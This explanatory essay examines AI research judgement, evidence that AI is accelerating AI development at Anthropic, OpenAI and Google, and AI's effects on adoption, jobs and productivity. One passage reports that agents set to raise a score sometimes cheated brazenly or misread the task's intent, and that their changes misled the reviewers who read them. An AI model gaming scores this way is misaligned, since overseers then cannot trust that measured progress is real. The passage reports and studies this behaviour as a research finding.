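AI agents do much better at research when they can test their ideas. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026, the same month as TASTE) describes agents that looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Public benchmarks already measured all ten. The agents proposed training methods and data, tried them, looked at the scores and tried again.

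The agents found fixes for all ten alignment failures without making the models less capable. Their best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers 20%, according to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*. The best methods also worked on safety benchmarks kept from the agents, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents are therefore unlikely to have merely found tricks for raising particular scores.

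An earlier Anthropic study had a similar result on a single problem, training a strong model using only supervision from a weaker one. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that agents outperformed human researchers. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined research, which cost about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*.

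Some people would count this as judgement. The agents had to decide which ideas to try and what to conclude from the results, and human scientists also develop judgement by finding out which of their ideas work. The successful tests on larger models support this view because the agents could not use those tests for feedback. An AI company that wants a less deceptive model may not care whether the method came from insight or persistence.

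The argument against models having exercised judgement is that people had chosen problems whose solutions could be checked quickly and clearly, so the agents needed much less of it. As with the Riemann proof, a great many attempts can make up for ordinary ideas. If one idea in 20 works well, a researcher who proposes a single idea has a 5% chance of success, while an agent that tests 60 has about a 95% chance. The comparison on deception also favoured the agents, because it set their best ideas against the average human idea.

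Agents pursuing a score can also stray from what people wanted. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which researchers gave agents scores to raise. The agents sometimes cheated brazenly or misunderstood the intent of the task, and it was hard to predict when. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, technical changes, and researchers who read through them often got the wrong impression. Somebody still had to judge whether a higher score meant the agents had solved the problem.

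The case against is stronger as a matter of definition, but trial and error still has a large practical role. Agents that can test hundreds of ideas cheaply need less judgement to get the same result, so less research depends on judgement as experiments get cheaper. Some judgement is still needed because somebody has to choose the problem and the measure of success, and some experiments cost too much to repeat. People at AI companies still make many of these decisions.

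Another way to measure judgement on checkable problems is to count the experiments an agent needs, since an agent with better judgement should waste fewer. Todd cites a benchmark in which models design experiments to improve an outcome, such as how well a model learns a particular task. Those with better research taste get the same result with less computing power. Progress on the benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. Models therefore seem to be getting better at choosing experiments when they can soon see the results, but TASTE suggests that this has not yet carried over to choosing among projects on paper.

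### What would show that the line had been crossed

The most convincing test would be to carry out projects that a model and experienced researchers disagree about. The model and the researchers would each choose between the same pairs of proposals without running any experiments. Wherever they disagreed, separate teams would carry out both projects, and a panel that did not know who had chosen each one would decide which had been more valuable. The model's judgement would be as good as the researchers' if its choices won about half the time, and better if they won clearly more often. A test that uses the researchers' own preferences as the answer key could not show that the model's judgement was better than theirs.

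With 100 disagreements, chance alone would often move the result by five percentage points and occasionally by ten, so the model would have to win about 60 to show that it was better. Settling all 100 would mean carrying out 200 projects. The human-written proposals behind TASTE allowed up to $15,000 a month for computing over four months, so the computing alone could cost $12 million. Agents might do some of the work more cheaply, but people would have to check it.

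Repeating METR's evaluation-design task could be an easier way to test models' judgement. METR's staff could grade designs by models and by colleagues without knowing who had made each one, and record which designs they later used. If staff used the models' designs as often as their colleagues' over several rounds, models would have crossed the threshold for this kind of research. Models would also have to catch mistaken instructions and ask questions at the right times about as reliably as experienced staff before a manager could trust their judgement on a whole project.

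## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

A model with poor research judgement can still speed up AI research by writing code, but progress need not speed up as much as the coding does. Suppose coding takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project, and AI makes it ten times faster. The coding now takes 3 hours and everything else still takes 70, so the whole project speeds up only about 1.4-fold. In general, if AI makes a share s of the work k times faster, the whole speeds up by

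1/(1 − s + s/k).

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Faster coding mainly helps with the design stage. A large training experiment can occupy thousands of chips for days, no matter how quickly someone wrote the code, and a company with more ideas than its chips can test has to choose among them.

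Computing power seems to be scarce. In August OpenAI restricted work on its newest class of models for security reasons, and within a week the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59%. Growth in similar work on other models offset about 85% of the decline, so researchers evidently had other uses for the chips.

Choosing what to try may be less of a limit when a benchmark can show which idea is better. Chan and colleagues cite an early experiment in which AI predicted which of two ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Models did much worse on TASTE, where they had to pick the proposal that experienced researchers would prefer.

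### From more code to more research

The arithmetic above assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work, but they can write more code when coding takes less time. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) worked out what this would mean for research, though he adds that some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding had once taken half of researchers' time, code output could at most have doubled, so an eightfold increase implies that the mix changed.

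Kwa's simplest model allows for this. If coding used to take a share β of researchers' time, and code output has grown by a factor M, their total output grows by

U = M^β.

Eight times as much code gives 2.8 times as much research if β is 0.5, and 1.9 times as much if β is 0.3. Kwa tried other assumptions about how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, and about whether AI helps less with the most important code. Most of them gave between 2.3 and 2.9 times as much research, if coding had taken half the time.

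Each line of code may also contribute less to research than it used to. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by 1.8, near the middle of that range, gives about 4.4, which lowers Kwa's estimate of the gain in research output to a factor of around 2. Researchers also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a web page for monitoring their agents. Kwa settled on a factor of about 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate.

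That is the gain in what each researcher produces, and research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which research progress is proportional to

(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

If researchers become 2.5 times as productive and computing power stays the same, research progresses about 1.7 times as fast. To double the pace of research, they would have to become 3.5 times as productive. The pace at which models improve would increase by less, because part of their improvement comes from larger training runs rather than research. Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift at Anthropic was so much higher partly because she was explaining a doubling in how fast models improve.

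### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct question is whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to. The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could turn down individual requests. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask to try them.

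The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, but it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted about equally well.

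The unreleased models help explain why METR found an acceleration that did not appear in Epoch's public data up to September. METR dated each of these models by when most Anthropic employees could use it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise steady progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. METR was more cautious, but it also found a lasting change more plausible once it included the newest unreleased models.

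Based on everything they had seen, most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. They also thought AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

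Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes intermediate measures, estimates of how fast training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

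METR had some independence from Anthropic. Chan and Huamani (2026) explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also had the right to reveal whether its findings depended on redacted evidence. These safeguards make it unlikely that METR misreported what it saw, but outsiders can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way.

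### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 was due to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence for this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

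Lifland and colleagues combined METR's two estimates, a twofold speed-up and an 80% share of it due to AI, to get a 1.7-fold effect of AI. Speed-ups from different causes multiply, so AI's effect times the effect of everything else must equal two. If AI supplies 80% of the speed-up on a multiplicative scale, its effect is 2^0.8, or about 1.7, and the other causes contribute 2^0.2, or about 1.15. Adding 80% of the extra pace to the old pace would give 1.8 instead.

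The result depends heavily on both inputs.

| Overall speed-up | AI's effect if its share is 50% | AI's effect if its share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

A speed-up of 1.7 times is therefore a reasonable central estimate, with a wide range around it. The figure surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

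Several other factors could reduce the share of the acceleration attributable to AI. Training runs have been getting larger for years, so they could explain an acceleration only if they had begun to grow faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident this was not the cause.

That leaves the computing power used for experiments, as opposed to final training runs. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) assumes that Anthropic increased this computing power in proportion to its researchers' productivity. On Greenblatt's formula, labour would then account for 55% of the gain and computing power for 45%. METR's 80% of that 55% is 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half. If AI accounted for 44% of a twofold speed-up, AI alone would give a speed-up of about 1.4 times.

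How far this lowers the estimate depends on how many chips Anthropic added for experiments. The gain from those chips could also be partly due to AI, if Anthropic would not have wanted them otherwise. But the distinction between gains from AI and gains from chips still matters for forecasts, because a company can copy a better research agent almost immediately, while more chips are expensive and take time to arrive.

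Hiring could have a similar effect. By the same formula, a company that doubled its research staff without any help from AI would do about 1.5 times as much research. The historical trend already includes hiring at the usual rate, so only unusually fast hiring would help explain an acceleration. METR had seen the headcount data when it made its estimate, and it thought that factors other than AI had played a large role in late 2025. October 2026 was the only period whose pace it attributed mostly to AI.

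Training aimed at the index could have raised scores without improving the models as much at other work. The index consists of tasks with checkable answers, and METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because Anthropic's models were less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

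An unusually slow earlier period could also exaggerate the acceleration. Suppose Anthropic's models had been gaining 10 points a year and then gained 19, a 1.9-fold acceleration. If their normal rate was 13.5 points a year, the pace has risen only 1.4-fold above normal.

Epoch's index, which Anthropic doesn't control, gives a rough check. The best models had been gaining about 14 points a year. If Anthropic had been on that trend in October 2025 and had then moved at twice the pace, its best model would have been about 15 points above the trend by November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 was 6 points above it. Anthropic's unreleased models may have been further ahead, but the public scores fit a doubling of the company's own slower pace much better than a doubling of the field's pace.

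Better records could separate these explanations. Chan and colleagues want companies to track how many researchers they employ, how they distribute computing power, how much of their research spending goes on capital rather than labour, and how their researchers divide their time. If Anthropic published its number of researchers and its distribution of computing power for each quarter since 2024, outsiders could estimate how much of the acceleration came from hiring and extra chips.

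### What OpenAI and Google report

OpenAI has published more detail than Anthropic about how its researchers use AI, but less about whether its models are improving faster as a result. Until June, its agents ran for less time than people worked, but in mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output for every day that people work. However, OpenAI measured running time rather than output, so an agent that spends eight hours failing at a task counts as a full workday.

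Use was also very uneven. The median researcher's agent use was worth more than $600 a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. By November the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These figures show how much researchers rely on agents, but not how much less research the company would do without them.

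Two other measures track research more directly. Researchers were contributing code faster, and in August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. The rise in experiments coincided with wider use of Codex, but OpenAI notes that the company also had much more computing power than in 2025. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these figures, because work that agents can't do will take up more of researchers' time.

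In its November report, OpenAI lists lines of code, experiments and an index called OpenAI ECI as outputs of research. Code and experiments are valuable only if they lead to better models, so faster growth in the index would be more useful evidence of acceleration. That evidence would still have the same weaknesses as Anthropic's index unless OpenAI also explained how its staff and computing power had changed. Agents' growing success on delegated tasks helps explain how AI could speed up research, but it does not measure the speed-up.

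People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to expand, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents produced by August. That fraction probably understates AI's part in planning, since a decision can take one sentence while the code that follows it takes thousands of lines. But it is consistent with what OpenAI said in November, when the company still described people as central to AI development.

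In October, by contrast, Google found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Humans still had to steer or contribute to 88% of code changes, but this doesn't rule out a large speed-up, because someone who steers an agent with two sentences may save hours of work. The stronger evidence against a speed-up is Google's internal capability index, which Decrypt reports had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

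By late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, was calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google released several models between the October finding and this statement, so AI's contribution may have grown. AI could also contribute a great deal to each new model without speeding up progress, for example if new ideas are becoming harder to find. Google's October finding deserves more weight for now because it rests on a measured trend.

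### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. In practice, the company has judged this by whether AI has doubled the overall pace of progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. Its published assessments moved closer to the threshold during 2026.

In February Anthropic argued that the risks from automated research were low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. In April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the company described AI's effect as "well short of" a sustained doubling. METR (2026) reviewed the February argument in May and found it inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had overlooked that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

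In August, Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR read a private version that was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but Anthropic also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

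In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It disagreed about the company's early warning threshold, because it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed it. After reading METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed.

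On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

METR's central estimates are consistent with that distinction. The twofold speed-up includes hiring and every other cause, whereas AI alone sped up research by a factor of about 1.7. If the part above 1 doubled every six months, for example, AI's effect would reach 2 in about three months. A company that expected such growth would meet the threshold on that expectation, before it could measure a doubling.

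The measurements are also too imprecise to show whether the effect is above or below 2. With METR's range for the overall speed-up and an 80% share for AI, the effect could be from 1.2 to 2.4. Anthropic would need several more models to narrow that range, and by then it might have passed the threshold months earlier. A policy that counts expected speed-ups avoids that delay, but it depends on the company forecasting its own progress honestly. The November announcement is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expected AI to double its pace of progress soon, but it adds little to the evidence that AI had already done so.

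## What adoption, jobs and output show

Most people whose work AI might change don't work for AI companies. Economists look for AI's effects on them in data on adoption, jobs and output, all of which can rise or stay flat for reasons unrelated to what the models can do.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | How many people have tried AI | How often they use it, and for what |
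| Share of firms using AI | How far AI has spread | Whether one employee uses it or all of them |
| Intensity of use | How much work people do with AI | Whether that work was worth doing |
| AI companies' revenue | What customers will pay | Free use, and any benefit beyond the price |
| Employment | Whether firms need more or fewer people | Changes in what people do within a job |
| Output per hour | Whether the same work produces more | Better quality that prices don't reflect |

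### Why adoption surveys disagree

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to a Census Bureau survey that asks a sample of businesses every two weeks whether they used it in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. Kent Applied, a consultancy, reports these figures from the Bureau's data on its page *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

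Other sources give figures more than twice as high. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), an investor's comparison, lists 55.9% from the business payments company Ramp and nearly 90% from the consultancy McKinsey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found 69%. Surveys of workers give different figures again. For example, *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) reports 35.9% from Statistics Canada.

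| Data | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | US businesses with employees | Any business function, past two weeks | 24.6% |
| Statistics Canada, March 2026 | Workers aged 15 to 69 | Generative AI at work, past 12 months | 35.9% |
| Ramp, September 2026 | US businesses in Ramp's payment data | A payment for AI that month | 55.9% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | The firm actively uses AI | 69% |
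| McKinsey, May–June 2026 | 1,719 people in 97 countries | Regular use in at least one function | Nearly 90% |

Firm size explains much of the disagreement. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, but large firms use AI more, so the share of firms using AI is lower than the share of employees who work for such firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, or 32% when weighted by employment. By October the share was about 41% among firms with at least 250 staff and between 21% and 24% among those with fewer than 50, according to Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

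The high figures also come from unusual samples. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) says payment data from Ramp show that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI, but the data cover only businesses whose payments Ramp can see. Payment data also miss firms whose staff use only free chatbots, and count a firm that buys a single subscription as a full adopter.

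The survey's wording also affects the adoption figure. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of firms said yes. When it began asking about any business function, the figure jumped to about 18% (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*). A builder who used AI only to write advertisements could have changed from no to yes without doing anything new. The series may have broken again on 19 October, when the Bureau, following an executive order, began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The 24.6% figure is from before that change.

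The share of US businesses using AI grew steadily under the survey wording used from November 2025 to October 2026. At that pace it would double in about 21 months, compared with 3.6 months for METR's time horizons. Firms also now seem to predict their own adoption fairly well. According to TechInformed's account of a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper, just over 20% of businesses expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. Three years ago, businesses expected much faster growth than they achieved.

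### How much people use AI, and what they pay

Adoption figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question the same as someone who runs agents all day. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. If AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would save 1.5 hours, or a little under 4% of a 40-hour week. Nine in ten executives reported no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, which is unsurprising given how little they used AI.

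French firms reported somewhat more. In a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 firms with at least 20 staff, 67% used generative AI in early 2026 (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of those, 31%, or about a fifth of all the firms, said they had already seen productivity gains. Neither survey shows how large the gains were, and managers can misjudge them as badly as the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed.

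Household surveys show widespread but mostly light use of AI. In June 2025, 57% of US adults said someone in their household had used AI in the past two months, according to USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026). The most common purpose was searching for information, and only 4.5% had used AI instead of hiring a person.

Revenue is a better measure of how heavily customers use AI, because heavy users usually pay more. The AI Futures Project's figures imply that the leading AI company's revenue grows tenfold in about 13 months at the recent pace of progress. The share of firms using AI has grown much more slowly, so a large part of the revenue growth probably came from existing customers using more.

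Revenue can understate growth in AI use when prices fall. If the price of a task fell by 85% and customers bought five times as many tasks, revenue would fall by a quarter. Revenue can also overstate AI's value for a while, since firms often pay for trials they later abandon, and some of the largest customers are start-ups spending investors' money on AI products that don't yet make a profit.

### Young workers in the United States

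The strongest sign of an effect on jobs concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees in total, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, economists' term for how much of the work a language model could in principle do or speed up.

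Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers opened mainly because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

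The gap doesn't show up in total employment because it affects a small group. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the exposed jobs. A 19% shortfall in that group is at most about 1% of all jobs in the sample, while total employment rose by about 6% over the same period.

Economists have proposed several explanations besides AI. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) points to remote work, using data on 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four countries. The jobs most exposed to AI are often ones people can do from home, and firms may be reluctant to hire beginners who would work without colleagues nearby.

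To test these explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations with that in the least exposed. Employment in the most exposed group fell by 17.9 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The relative fall was 17.8 points after allowing for interest rates, 15.2 after allowing for remote work, and 9.1 after allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation. Allowing for all three reduced it to 8.0 points, with a standard error of 5.7, which is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

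AI's effect on employment is hard to separate from the effect of education. A weak market for graduates would hurt AI-exposed occupations most, whatever its cause. But if AI is best at the kind of knowledge people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. Two findings suggest AI is at least part of the cause. The gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree, and it is concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do a task for them. Employment of young people was flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work.

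Some of the gap between exposed and less exposed jobs began before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that the discrepancy between the surveys and ADP's data is concentrated in education, health care and public administration. It describes the results as patterns, not estimates of what AI caused.

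### France and Canada

A French study of more than 1,500 occupations found a similar pattern in hiring. The Banque de France published it on 8 October as a post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues in *Generative AI*. Since November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). This gap was smaller for older workers.

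Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not clearly differ from that at other firms. A firm that used to lose and replace 100 people a year but now loses 72 can hire 28% fewer people and stay the same size. AI might have caused the fall in hiring, or employees might be staying put because they expect few openings elsewhere. A slump in technology or finance would also reduce hiring and departures in exposed occupations.

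Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't controls for changes that affect the whole economy, but the firms that adopt AI may already be doing better. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that employment and sales rose at French firms after they adopted AI, though some uses, such as administration, were associated with falling employment. A growing firm can therefore need fewer people for paperwork while its total headcount rises.

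Statistics Canada found less sign of an effect. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) compared occupations by their exposure to AI and by how far AI complements the people who do the work. Employment generally grew in all of them between November 2022 and December 2025. A newer study by the agency, covered in MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, looked at hiring of young people. According to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026), youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a broader cause.

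Other changes in the Canadian economy could still hide an effect of AI. Mehdi and Frenette mention adjustment after the pandemic, rapid demographic change and trade tensions with the United States. Population growth can raise employment in every kind of job, and tariffs mostly hurt manufacturing, where exposure to AI is low, so exposed jobs would look healthier by comparison. The Bank of Canada did find that the risk of unemployment in highly exposed occupations had risen since 2019, mainly because unemployed people took longer to find work there. That matches the American and French evidence on hiring, but the comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release.

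Last winter the Census Bureau asked US firms how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% reported no effect, 2.3% said AI had raised employment and 2.0% said it had lowered it. These answers are evidence against large job losses so far. They are weaker evidence about young workers, because a manager who hired three graduates instead of four might not think of that as an effect of AI.

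### From tasks to growth

Economists usually estimate AI's effect on growth by working upwards from tasks. If AI makes tasks that account for 10% of the economy's costs 20% cheaper, the economy can produce the same output for 2% less. For small changes, then,

gain in productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving.

Productivity here means output from a given amount of labour and capital together.

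In the best-known calculation of this kind, *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI could affect tasks worth about 20% of US output, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments with writers and call-centre staff suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the saving in total costs was about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.1% a year.

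The share of tasks AI can do and the cost of using it have changed more than the other inputs. The 20% figure described the language models of 2023, which could help with tasks that take a few minutes, whereas public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on software tasks whose results can be checked. The 23% figure came from a study of computer vision, where firms often had to build their own systems. Firms can now rent a general-purpose agent, and prices keep falling. Good trials of recent models are rare, so there is less evidence that the average saving per task has changed.

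These inputs are multiplied together, so changes in them compound. If firms could profitably automate half of the exposed tasks instead of 23%, the ten-year gain would be about 1.4%. Doubling the saving as well would make it 2.9%, and then doubling the share of exposed tasks would make it 5.8%, almost nine times Acemoglu's figure.

Several later estimates are higher than Acemoglu's, though they don't all measure the same thing. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's *AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024) used his formula with inputs from other studies and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about as much as he expected in ten years. The Penn Wharton Budget Model (2025) projected a gain of 1.5% by 2035. Anthropic estimated in November 2025 that its current models could add 1.8 points a year to growth in output per worker if everybody adopted them over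 a decade, then lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks the models got wrong. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives expect AI to raise productivity at their own firms by 1.4% over the next three years, though most have seen no effect yet.

In its review of this literature, BNP Paribas notes that the results depend on the assumptions. Most of these estimates describe AI that does existing tasks more cheaply, and largely leave out new products and faster scientific research, which could matter more in the long run. But the tasks AI doesn't do limit growth, as they do in AI research. If AI did 20% of the economy's work at no cost, the same resources could produce at most 25% more. Explosive growth would require AI to take over nearly all tasks, or to speed up innovation in the rest.

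### Why output lags behind ability

Even a large effect of AI would take years to show up clearly in national output. Suppose annual growth in output per hour normally varies by about one percentage point around its average, and AI adds half a point. The average over n years is uncertain by about 1/√n points, so the extra growth would be twice the uncertainty only after 16 years. An effect of less than 0.1 points a year, as Acemoglu predicted, would be too small to detect.

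The effect may also be delayed. The economic historian Paul David described a precedent in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but around 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took roughly two more decades to reach half, and manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s. Owners waited partly because their steam-driven plants still worked. A firm can subscribe to an AI model in minutes, so firms should adopt AI with much less delay, but reorganising the work, as factory owners eventually did, still takes time.

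Reorganisation can make productivity appear to fall at first, which Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper of that name. Suppose a firm's 100 staff produce goods worth $10,000 an hour, and it moves ten of them to cleaning up its data and redesigning its procedures. Output drops to $9,000 an hour, so measured productivity falls by 10%, because the accounts don't count the new procedures as output. A year later, all 100 are back at their usual work and, with AI, produce $11,500 an hour. The measured gain now overstates AI's own contribution, because part of it is a return on the year of unrecorded work.

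Kristina McElheran and colleagues found this J-curve pattern among US manufacturers between 2017 and 2021 in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). Productivity fell after firms adopted AI, especially at older firms, while the earliest adopters that survived later grew faster. The study mostly covers AI from before ChatGPT, so generative AI may not follow the same curve. A fall in productivity alone also can't show that a firm is on a J-curve, because a firm that wasted its money would see the same fall.

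### Weak tools or slow organisations

Slow adoption could mean that AI isn't very useful yet, or that it is very useful but firms haven't adapted to it. *AI as Normal Technology* takes the second possibility seriously, as would anyone who accepts the comparison with electricity. The two explanations imply different results when either the tools or the organisation changes.

| Observation | If the tools are too weak | If organisations hold them back |
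|---|---|---|
| New firms compared with old rivals | Similar output per worker | New firms pull ahead |
| A better model arrives and procedures stay the same | Results improve quickly | Results barely change |
| A firm redesigns its work around the same model | Little gain | Large gain |
| People who work for themselves | Try AI and use it little | Use it heavily and earn more |

The current evidence is only suggestive. Yotzov and colleagues found that younger firms use AI more, which fits the idea that older organisations are held back, but young firms are also common in industries where AI is most useful. The Census Bureau's figures fit the idea less well. Businesses with one to four staff don't need a committee's approval to adopt AI, yet 23.3% of them use it, little more than half the share among the largest firms. Many of these small businesses are probably shops, restaurants or builders,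 so a fair comparison would have to be between firms in the same industry.

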